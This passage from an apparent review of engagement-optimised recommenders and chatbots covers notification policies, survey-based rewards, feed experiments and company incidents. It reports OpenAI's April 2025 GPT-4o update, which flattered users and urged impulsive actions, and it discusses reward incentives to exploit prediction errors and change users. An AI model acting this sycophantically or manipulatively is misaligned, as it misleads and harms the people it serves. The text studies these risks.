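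Subtracting Q(drop) from Q(send) can change who gets a notification. Suppose a daily visitor clicks 60 per cent of notifications but would open the app anyway, so Q is 50.1 for sending and 50.0 for dropping. An occasional visitor clicks only 10 per cent, but Q is 5.5 for sending and 5.0 for dropping. Sending adds 0.5 for the occasional visitor and 0.1 for the daily one, so the new policy favours the occasional visitor, whereas a click predictor would favour the daily one. The new policy may send no notifications to the people who click most often.

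In a live test, the new policy performed about as well as the old system at first, then overtook it as it retrained each day on its own data. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions but don't give its size. They used an automatic controller to keep the share of notifications sent close to the old system's. The gain therefore came from better choices of which notifications to send, and isn't evidence that people prefer fewer.

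Before training, Horizon also checks whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. It looks for a feature of the state that the system's actions affect and that also predicts reward. Rawat explains that if nothing in the current state predicts the next one, reinforcement learning adds nothing to an ordinary predictor. The check closely resembles Everitt and colleagues' test for a control incentive. The feature could be harmless, such as how recently someone visited, but it could also be the user's habits.

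Instagram applied the same idea without reinforcement learning. According to Meta (2022), its older system for daily digests of stories held back notifications that people seemed unlikely to click, while the newer one estimates how much difference each notification makes. Meta reports that this substantially reduced the number sent, with no decline in engagement. The result shows only that the extra notifications weren't increasing engagement.

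### Choosing how many to send

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control*, trained another Facebook policy to choose how many promotional notifications each person gets per day, such as suggestions of new friends. The policy picks one of six frequencies, and a separate system picks the content. The reward is

R = m − εf

where m is a weighted sum of two daily usage measures, f is the number of notifications and ε is a cost for each one. The researchers set the cost by hand over two or three rounds of A/B tests, in discussion with product managers. Its purpose was to save computing resources.

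They tested the policy on five types of notification, with around 50 million users for each, and compared it with Facebook's existing hand-written rules.

| Notification type | Number sent | Daily usage measures | Usage per notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.0% | +6.6% | +12% |
| 2 | −7.6% | +11.7% | +19% |
| 3 | +0.9% | +17.2% | +16% |
| 4 | −5% | No clear change | +5% |
| 5 | +6.3% | +12.3% | +6% |

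The policy sent fewer notifications of three types and more of two. Without the cost term, usage per notification fell, and the researchers had to stop the experiment early. The system also limits notifications by sending the smallest number that achieves a set share of the possible gain, usually between 75 and 100 per cent. If five notifications a day would bring the full gain and two would bring 80 per cent of it, a person gets two at a setting of 75 per cent. Much of the restraint therefore came from the designers, who wanted to save resources, rather than from the policy learning that interruptions annoy people.

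For one notification type, the researchers also compared users by activity level. The policy cut notifications by 20.6 per cent for the most active group and 10.8 per cent for the least active, while usage rose in both. These comparisons are less reliable than the overall results because the researchers grouped users by their activity during the test, which the notifications could have affected.

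Liu and colleagues' main argument for planning ahead is that it can justify sending more notifications. A short-sighted system would never contact an inactive user, but they write that several waves of notifications could change this person's behaviour, "turning the user into a regular active one". The same reward that leads the system to send a busy user fewer notifications can thus lead it to prompt an inactive user repeatedly. That person may have missed something they value, or may have been glad to use Facebook less. The test measured usage and the number of notifications, so it couldn't distinguish between these cases.

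### A year of fewer notifications

Meta's analysts later described a much longer test in which some Facebook users got only a few notifications. Visits fell at first, then slowly recovered. After a year, these people were using Facebook more than those who got the usual number, and Meta says they were also more satisfied. The analysts say fewer interruptions eventually led people to open the app more on their own.

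Facebook's frequency policy could hardly have learned this. It made one decision a day, and Liu and colleagues tried discount factors from 0.25 to 0.9, so the longest effective horizon was about ten days. At γ = 0.9, a visit 90 days later counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a visit today. The training histories also covered only 30 decisions per person.

Suppose, as an invented example, that sending fewer notifications cuts usage by 2 per cent on the first day. Usage then rises steadily until it is 1 per cent above its original level after a year, and stays there. The discounted gain outweighs the loss only if γ is above about 0.9976, an effective horizon of nearly 14 months. With any shorter horizon, sending more notifications gives a higher return, so in this example a longer horizon makes the policy less intrusive.

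Fewer of the visits in Meta's test followed a notification, so the increase is better evidence of value to users than most retention gains are. Some of the visits could still be habitual.

More recently, Wang and colleagues added rewards for later activity in the session to Pinterest's notification ranking. Successful sessions rose by 0.14 per cent and weekly active users by about 0.11 per cent. The test extended the reward horizon over a session rather than a year, and it concerned which notifications to favour.

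### Losses that recover and losses that don't

Ranking changes can follow the same pattern. Cunningham and colleagues recount that YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-like. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a group without the change.

Facebook ran a similar test in reverse, removing many of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. The most important were those against clickbait and pages built mainly to show ads. After a month, this group saw about 0.4 per cent more posts and was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active than other users. In both cases, a typical launch test of one or two weeks would probably have favoured the worse feed.

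But an early loss doesn't always lead to a later gain. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed, their time on the service had fallen 3 per cent after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that people with chronological feeds kept spending less time and returning less often for months or years. A company therefore has to run its test long enough to find out whether a feed that lowers engagement at first will raise it later.

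Signals of dislike can help too, even though people rarely give them. Facebook found that people used negative reactions about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. It trained a model to predict dislikes, partly from clicks on the small X that hides a post, and used the predictions in ranking. Ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3 per cent, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. In a separate 15-day test, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent.

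### Turning survey answers into a reward

In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google (2022) added survey answers to the reward of a REINFORCE recommender like YouTube's and tested it on a large commercial platform. The survey asks people to rate a recent item from 1 to 5. Only about 2 per cent respond, so there are thousands of views for each answer.

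The researchers first checked whether the survey provided information that watch time and similar measures did not. In more than two million responses, people who finished a larger share of an item tended to rate it higher. But people who finished the same share of different items often gave very different ratings.

To fill in missing survey answers, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict whether someone would rate an item 4 or 5, which they counted as satisfied. The network uses the recommender's descriptions of the user and the item, plus the time spent. Because most ratings are high, a model could simply predict that everyone is satisfied. The researchers therefore gave low ratings three to five times as much weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the actual mix of answers. They prevented this training from changing the recommender's descriptions,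 and left the predictions out of the reward until they were good enough.

The reward multiplies engagement by the predicted probability of satisfaction, p. If p is below 0.75, the reward is zero. Suppose one video gets ten minutes of viewing with p = 0.70, and another gets six minutes with p = 0.90. Multiplication alone gives 7.0 and 5.4, so the longer-watched video scores higher. With the cut-off, the scores are 0 and 5.4. In live tests, both versions reduced unsatisfying engagement, but only the version with the cut-off significantly increased satisfying engagement.

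The main live test ran for more than a month and compared this reward with one based only on engagement:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Engagement predicted to be satisfying | +0.23% |
| Engagement predicted to be unsatisfying | −0.93% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissed recommendations | −3.03% |

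The actual survey answers are the most direct evidence, but there were few of them, so the researchers relied mainly on the two measures of predicted satisfaction. These come from a separate model with different inputs and a different design. Likes, dislikes and dismissals also improved. The satisfaction network wasn't trained on them, so it is less likely that the policy had only learned to raise one model's predictions.

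Engagement is still a factor in the reward, so an item that someone would value but not open gets no reward, and neither does an evening away from the service. Like the "unlike" button, the survey is also limited to one item at a time.

### Who answers, and what the answers mean

Christakopoulou and colleagues suggest that people may be more likely to answer a survey when they loved the item. Suppose 3 per cent of satisfied viewers respond but only 1 per cent of dissatisfied ones do. If a video satisfies 60 of every 100 viewers, about 82 per cent of the answers will be positive. At these rates, a video that satisfies only half its viewers would get 75 per cent positive answers and reach the cut-off. Giving low ratings more weight doesn't fix this, because the researchers then match the predictions to the people who answered, not to everyone who watched. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*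 (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same live results and cites the team's earlier work on correcting for differences in response rates.

The wording of a survey also affects the answers. Staff from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has used a five-option scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", on which four of the options are favourable. Answers also differ depending on whether a survey asks if a post makes you angry or if it would make people angry. When survey answers are used as the reward, a system trained on one question could therefore favour different posts from a system trained on another.

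Predictions add another problem, because a policy that seeks high scores will favour videos that the model overrates. Suppose every video satisfies 70 per cent of its viewers, but the predictions are typically off by about 0.1 in either direction. About 30 per cent of the videos would then pass the 0.75 cut-off through error alone. This is a serious concern when predictions are as rough as those of one platform, which reported a correlation of 0.2, equivalent to only 4 per cent of the variation in answers. In Google's test, the actual answers improved along with the predictions, so these errors didn't cancel out the benefit within a month.

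Christakopoulou and colleagues found that information about the user predicted survey answers just as well as information about the item did. A long-horizon policy could therefore also raise predicted satisfaction by keeping people who rate everything highly, or by making people less demanding. Nothing in the results shows that this happened, but using satisfaction as the reward doesn't remove the incentive to change users.

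*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) also covers satisfaction prediction, in this case for AI-written summaries in search results. It combines behaviour records and explicit scores from a user study and a commercial search engine. If developers used such predictions to train the system that writes the summaries, errors in them could do more damage than in a recommender, because the system could write new text that exploits those errors.

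### The changes that companies keep

Most of these successes helped the companies too. Google's cut in mobile ads was good for business, Meta's users eventually visited more, and YouTube regained its lost watch time. Companies have good reasons to keep and publicize such changes. They would be less likely to keep a change that made people happier but permanently reduced their visits, so the published cases probably overstate how often user satisfaction and retention go together.

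The choice of survey questions can introduce the same bias. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but others didn't. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on whether using such answers in ranking improves retention. If a company tries many questions and keeps the one that best predicts retention, the survey becomes partly another proxy for retention. Cunningham and colleagues also say that a platform can experiment with wording until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change to ranking.

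Companies may give up engagement to improve retention, but they also respond to the demands of advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press, and act on their own ethical views. These motives can justify a change even if it never recovers the visits it loses. Training a policy only on return visits would not favor such a change.

A gain in satisfaction with a service may not measurably improve people's lives. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. In a test that year, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with the service rose by 0.5 per cent. But when the company surveyed 100,000 people about their general wellbeing, it found no difference between those with the recent changes and a group that had gone without them for six months.

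## Independent field experiments, audits and surveys

Researchers outside the platforms can rarely change the algorithm, but they can install browser extensions that rearrange volunteers' feeds, pay people to stay off a service, or run automated accounts that watch videos. They can also ask people about their mood, regrets and politics, which companies seldom report.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

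Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking by comparing the tweets it selected with the tweets users said they valued (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). Around the time of the study, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and spending at least two minutes on a tweet.

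In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked timeline before they could read them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, which is what the chronological feed would have shown. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, reporting how each one made them feel, how its author seemed to feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

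The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one. As a rough guide, a difference of 0.2 means that a random tweet from the engagement timeline would score higher than a random chronological tweet about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the timelines did not differ.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
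| Author seems angry | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Tweet is partisan | Not asked | +0.24 |
| Tweet is hostile to the other side | Not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | Not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the engagement timeline only slightly more than a plain list of recent tweets, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the plain list. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement timeline.

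The researchers had expected the engagement timeline to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that platforms test their rankings for retention, and that people should return to a feed that makes them feel good. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety. So even if Twitter chose its ranking to increase return visits, that didn't produce a calmer feed.

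Milli and colleagues also ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. This timeline was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets that came from the other party or attacked the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell greatly and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not increase. Ranking by stated preference can therefore improve a feed by its readers' own standards while leaving a problem that affects others.

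The audit surveyed people's reactions to single tweets, which may differ from the effect of scrolling past them. It didn't measure mood over days or weeks. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence, because people find some of the accounts they follow through the engagement timeline, and tweets from those accounts then appear in the chronological one.

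### Paying people to stay away

Researchers can study how using a service affects people's lives by randomly assigning some users to stop. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, did this with Facebook in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They asked 2,743 users how much money they would want in exchange for deactivating their accounts, then paid a random subset to do it.

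People who left Facebook spent less time online and more time on other activities, including socialising with family and friends and watching television alone. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their self-reported wellbeing, which covered things like happiness and anxiety, rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. This gain was small, and because people knew they had quit, some of it may reflect what they expected to feel.

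People who had been paid to deactivate Facebook still used it much less than the comparison group after the payments ended. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* reports that the price people wanted for deactivating also fell by 14 per cent. The break may have weakened a habit, or people may have discovered that they missed Facebook less than they had expected. Either way, their earlier use was a poor guide to how much they would value the service after a break.

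*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a second experiment, which tested habit and self-control separately. It studied how American adults used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) describes the experiment, which had 1,933 participants and ran in three-week periods during 2020.

In the third period, one randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Someone who cut an hour a day would have earned about $52. The group's use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that using these apps is partly a habit. The researchers had told people at the start of the second period whether they would be paid. Anyone who understood that using an app now makes it harder to cut down later had a reason to start cutting down before the payments began.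 Allcott and colleagues conclude that people pay little attention to how their habits form.

The researchers also gave a random group a phone feature for setting daily time limits on each app, which people usually couldn't override immediately. The feature reduced use substantially, even though nobody paid them to use it and a person who always stuck to their plans would not have needed it. Combining these results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. For someone who spends two hours a day on these apps, that would be about 37 minutes.

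This supports the earlier two-selves model's assumption that people often use a service for longer than they would choose in advance. But the 31 per cent figure depends on the economic model, and it covers everything that draws people to their phones, including messages from friends. The experiment doesn't show how much of that figure comes from the way a feed ranks posts.

### Turning the algorithm off, and on

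Removing the ranking isolates the feed's effect better than removing the whole service. Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton University, and co-workers removed the ranking in a collaboration with Meta during the 2020 US election. They studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram and gave a random group a chronological feed for three months. This group spent much less time on the services, but Milli and colleagues report that the change had no significant effect on affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike supporters of the other party.

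In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of turning X’s feed algorithm on and off. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. They could measure both effects because some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one.

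Turning the algorithm on increased engagement and moved people's opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. Turning it off had no comparable effect in the other direction.

According to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, this asymmetry arose because people followed new accounts while the algorithm was on and kept following them after it was turned off. The chronological feed therefore continued to show posts from those accounts. The study found no effect on which party people said they supported, perhaps because political identity changes more slowly than opinions on current issues.

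This weakens the reassurance from the Facebook and Instagram experiment, whose participants had used an algorithmic feed before the researchers removed it. If the feed had changed their opinions or the accounts they followed, three months without it might not have reversed the change. The null result shows that removing the algorithm for a few months has little effect on polarisation, but not what effect years of using it had.

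### Rearranging posts on real feeds

A chronological feed changes many things at once, so its effects on politics may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead changed how much people saw of one kind of post. They used a language model to score political posts on X for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. If a post expressed at least four of them, a browser extension could move it up or down the feed.

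The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. Those who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their comparison group. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of the posts rated the other party 2.48 degrees colder. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

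In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness about 4 points lower, out of 100. But the survey after the experiment found no significant difference in either emotion, which suggests that the effect was brief.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but a study of this size could easily miss a change that a company would care about. People marked 4.15 per cent of posts as favourites with fewer hostile posts and 4.96 per cent without the change. Chance could explain this drop of about a sixth, even though it is far larger than the changes platforms look for in their own tests.

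*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, longer and larger experiment, which tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Two rankings promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third added news from 95 reliable outlets. A fourth replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties, and the fifth replaced some with ones that a language model predicted both sides would value.

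The analysis covered 9,386 people who kept the researchers' browser extension installed for at least a week. Across all five rankings, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, with a margin of error about as large. The two most effective rankings were the one that added news and the one that demoted insults and outrage.

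User wellbeing didn't change. The researchers measured it with the WHO-5, a questionnaire about how often in the past two weeks a person has felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. The average difference was −0.003 standard deviations, plus or minus about 0.04. People's experiences on the services became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index covering things like meaningful connections and upsetting content. The rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes accounted for most of this decline, so a feed that reduces hostility between parties may also be less pleasant to use.

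Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day from an average of about 5.5, and time on Reddit fell by 0.20 minutes from about 1.8. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes from about 3. Stray and colleagues take this as evidence that a platform can reduce polarisation without necessarily losing engagement. Some caution about the pooled figures is warranted because they nearly match those for the two rankings that only reordered posts. The five separate estimates for X average only about 0.13 minutes, and the ranking meant to appeal to both parties reduced time on X by half a minute.

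The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey. Dropout was similar in every group, which makes bias between groups less likely, but those who stayed may have been unusually tolerant of the changes.

### Bots that copy real viewers

People might watch extreme videos because YouTube recommends them or because they would seek them out anyway. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) uses automated accounts to separate these explanations. The accounts first copy a real person's viewing and then follow the recommendations.

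The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen had recorded. The researchers chose 125 histories, 93 of which included a lot of far-right content. For each history, four bots watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four bots. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The second always picked the top recommendation in the sidebar, the third picked randomly from the sidebar, and the fourth picked randomly from the homepage.

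On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the one that copied the person. The difference was small for people who watched mainly centrist content and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. The researchers also had bots switch from watching a far-right viewer's history to watching a centrist's. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched about 30 videos from the centrist's history, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

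Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly explain what they watch, and that recommendations, if anything, have a moderating influence. Their findings are good evidence against the claim that YouTube in 2023 steered the typical far-right viewer toward ever more extreme videos. The researchers say they can't test what happened before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

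The design also can't detect whether a system changes its users, because bots have no opinions to change. YouTube had already been recommending videos to the real people in the panel, so some of what the researchers count as a person's own preference may be the result of earlier recommendations.

Moderate recommendations would not rule out user tampering either. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender hardened partisans' views by showing them posts from the other side. A bot that followed those recommendations would have seen a more balanced mix for a while, and the audit would have counted this as moderation. The audit's bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. A recommender that plans around when people come back might treat such an account differently from a real one.

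### Less use and a different feed

Some of these results seem to conflict. Quitting Facebook for a month made people slightly happier and less polarised, while a chronological feed, which also reduced use, left polarisation unchanged. Six months of friendlier rankings reduced polarisation a little but did not improve wellbeing.

The wellbeing results may differ because time away from a platform and a better feed are different treatments. People who deactivated Facebook gained time for friends and family, whereas the new rankings changed total desktop time on the three services by only about 11 seconds a day. The margin of error on the WHO-5 result rules out an average improvement as large as 0.09 standard deviations from these rankings. But participants spent less than nine minutes a day on the altered feeds, so a change that also covered their phones might have had a larger effect.

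People who quit could become less polarised simply because they hear less about politics. They also knew less about the news, which fits this explanation. A chronological feed still shows political posts, but in a different order. The re-ranking experiments affected polarisation more than the chronological feed did, probably because they targeted posts that make people dislike the other party. Their effects were still small, and neither found a lasting improvement in mood.

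### Why these studies can't isolate reinforcement learning

Most of the field experiments compare a whole system with its absence or with a different kind of feed. X's algorithmic feed differs from the chronological one in the posts it can draw on, the responses it predicts, the weights it gives them and the accounts it introduces. If people's opinions change after they turn on the algorithmic feed, any of these differences could be the cause.

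Milli and colleagues describe no planning ahead in Twitter's ranking, and a system that optimises only for immediate engagement is enough to explain a feed full of angry tweets. The audit is therefore strong evidence about ranking by engagement but weak evidence about systems that optimise over long periods. Twitter's A/B tests complicate this a little, because using retention to choose between rankings could favour one that influences people over time, as in the simulations of selection among predictors.

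YouTube has tested reinforcement learning in its recommender, so the bot audit may have included a system that optimizes for longer-term rewards. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared YouTube's recommendations with people's own choices, not with recommendations from a system that optimizes only for immediate rewards. Comparing YouTube with a service that doesn't use reinforcement learning wouldn't help much either, because their videos and audiences would also differ.

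The deactivation and time-limit experiments are even less direct evidence of what engagement rewards cause. They show that some use is habitual and that people would like to use these services less, but some of this would probably also be true of a service with a simple chronological feed.

### A test that could

An experiment to test the effect of a policy's horizon, or how far ahead it counts rewards, would randomly assign people to policies that differ only in horizon. The policies would choose from the same videos, use the same kind of neural network and use the same reward for each video, such as watch time plus likes. One would have a discount factor of zero, so it would count only the immediate reward, and the other would also count rewards over the following weeks. A third group could get recommendations from an ordinary click predictor, to separate the effect of the training method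 from that of the horizon.

Each policy would have to learn only from its own group. If the policies shared their logs, the myopic one would train on data from people whom the other had already changed. The engineers should also settle the myopic policy's design in advance, because choosing the version with the best retention could bring back an incentive to influence users.

Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, and Kuaishou's gain in app openings took 100 days to level off, so the test should run for at least six months. The researchers would survey people before the test starts and every month afterwards, using the WHO-5 well-being questionnaire and questions about sleep, whether people used the service longer than they meant to, and whether they were glad they had used it. They would need to contact people outside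 the app so that those who had stopped using it could still answer.

A common rule of thumb is that an experiment needs 16/d² people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of d standard deviations. About 2,000 people per group would be enough to detect an effect as large as that of quitting Facebook (0.09). An effect of 0.03, close to the change in polarisation from the alternative rankings, would require almost 18,000 completed surveys per group.

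If only 40 per cent of participants completed the final survey, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, two groups would need about 89,000 people in total at the start. Stray and colleagues spent more than $400,000 to recruit 9,386 participants, so at that rate recruiting 89,000 would cost nearly $4 million. Adjusting for people's answers before the test would reduce the number needed. A platform could also invite its own users and change what they see on their phones.

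The researchers should also record which videos the long-horizon policy showed that the myopic one would have ranked low. If these were mostly useful videos with modest click rates, and people came back more often and were happier that they had, the longer horizon would have improved the service. If people came back more often but slept worse or more often wished they had stopped sooner, the policy would probably have been exploiting habit or weak self-control. If people's tastes changed but their wellbeing did not, the result would be harder to judge, so it would help to ask people at the start which changes they would welcome.

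An experiment could give every group the same feed in its last few weeks, as in Google's ads tests. Any remaining difference in what people clicked or how they felt would then reflect a lasting effect of the earlier policy.

Harm to a small minority, like the vulnerable users in the chatbot experiments, would be much harder to detect. If the long-horizon policy lowered wellbeing by half a standard deviation for 2 per cent of people and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 160,000 people per group. If the researchers could identify the vulnerable people beforehand, 64 per group would be enough. They could start with people who say before the test that they have tried and failed to cut down.

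## Company records, incidents and court cases

Without a test of that kind, evidence of what deployed systems have done to their users has to come from company announcements, leaked documents and legal cases. These sources describe real services at full scale, but they seldom show whether an algorithm learned a behavior or people built it in. In many of the best-known cases, no one has documented any use of reinforcement learning.

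### YouTube gives up counting clicks

In 2011, YouTube's recommendation team trained its system to maximise clicks, and video views rose sharply. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the team then noticed that people were switching from video to video instead of finishing long ones.

YouTube began ranking suggested videos by watch time in March 2012 and did the same for search results later that year. YouTube said in a post, which Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* dates to August, that it now favoured videos that increased viewing time "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter", so a video could get credit for what people watched after it. The company described the result as less clicking and more watching.

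YouTube also took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, but the post offers no separate measure of happiness. In response to the metric, some video makers shortened their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this wouldn't help, because it was counting how much a video added to the whole session.

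YouTube also had to correct its watch time metric. Fortune (2019) reports that YouTube changed its recommendations in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, measured by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes, and that by 2019 it also had a metric called "quality watch time".

YouTube didn't mention reinforcement learning in its 2012 posts, and the REINFORCE recommender came years later. People chose both targets. The hopping was a by-product of predicting clicks, and these accounts give no evidence that the system planned it.

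### Facebook rewards conversation

In January 2018, Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, especially among friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the service but find that time more valuable.

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal used internal documents to describe how Facebook scored interactions. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30, before adjustments for how close the users' relationship was. On that scale, ten substantial comments in an angry argument counted as much as 300 likes.

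Facebook's researchers warned that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They also reported that political parties in Europe had begun posting more attacks because attacks spread further. One Polish party's team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative. The people writing the posts had learned what Facebook's ranking formula rewarded, so this harm can occur without any change in readers' tastes.

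The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that starting in 2017, Facebook weighted all emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times as heavily as a like. In 2019, company data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity didn't fall.

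Staff had more trouble changing another term, which predicted how much more engagement a post would get after someone reshared it. Facebook dropped the term for posts about civic matters and health. But according to an internal memo from 2020, Zuckerberg was unwilling to go further if that materially reduced the interactions metric.

The company answered that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, so a ranking change couldn't be their source. It also said it was working to reduce the spread of posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Neither reply rules out the possibility that the formula increased the amount of angry content in the feed.

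According to published accounts, Facebook's feed used a weighted sum of predictions, with weights that people set, rather than a system that learned a long-term policy. The outcome was still unintended, since Facebook had meant to make the feed friendlier.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By OpenAI's own account, the GPT-4o case does involve reinforcement learning. The company released an update to the model in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

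OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a useful extra signal can push a model toward flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 7 and 9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest reply wins by 7.7 to 7.2. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering reply wins by 7.6 to 7.1. Training then favors the flattering reply, even though each reply's score on each signal is the same as before.

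OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version, as would be expected with a model that tells people what they like to hear. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable test results and launched.

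By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

These accounts are unusually frank, but they don't isolate the cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal. Its explanation is still plausible, because the experiments on approval training produced the same fault under controlled conditions.

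In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That could help, because people may tire of flattery. But optimizing over a longer period can also reward a chatbot for changing what satisfies its users.

### Return visits at chatbot companies

Later reporting suggests that retention also influenced the decision to launch. The New York Times reported in November 2025, citing employees, that the version OpenAI chose had done well in tests partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. If so, return visits influenced which model OpenAI chose, even if they weren't part of the training reward. Selection among predictors had a similar effect in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues.

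The newspaper also reported that the head of ChatGPT had declared an internal emergency in October 2025, with a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. That goal is not evidence that anyone trained a model on daily user numbers. In August 2025, OpenAI had said that it didn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that the product is useful.

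Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta contractors were helping to train customisable chatbots to message users first, in order to bring them back. A bot could follow up only within 14 days, and only if the user had already sent at least five messages. The model wrote the messages, but people chose the tactic and set those limits.

### When users say goodbye

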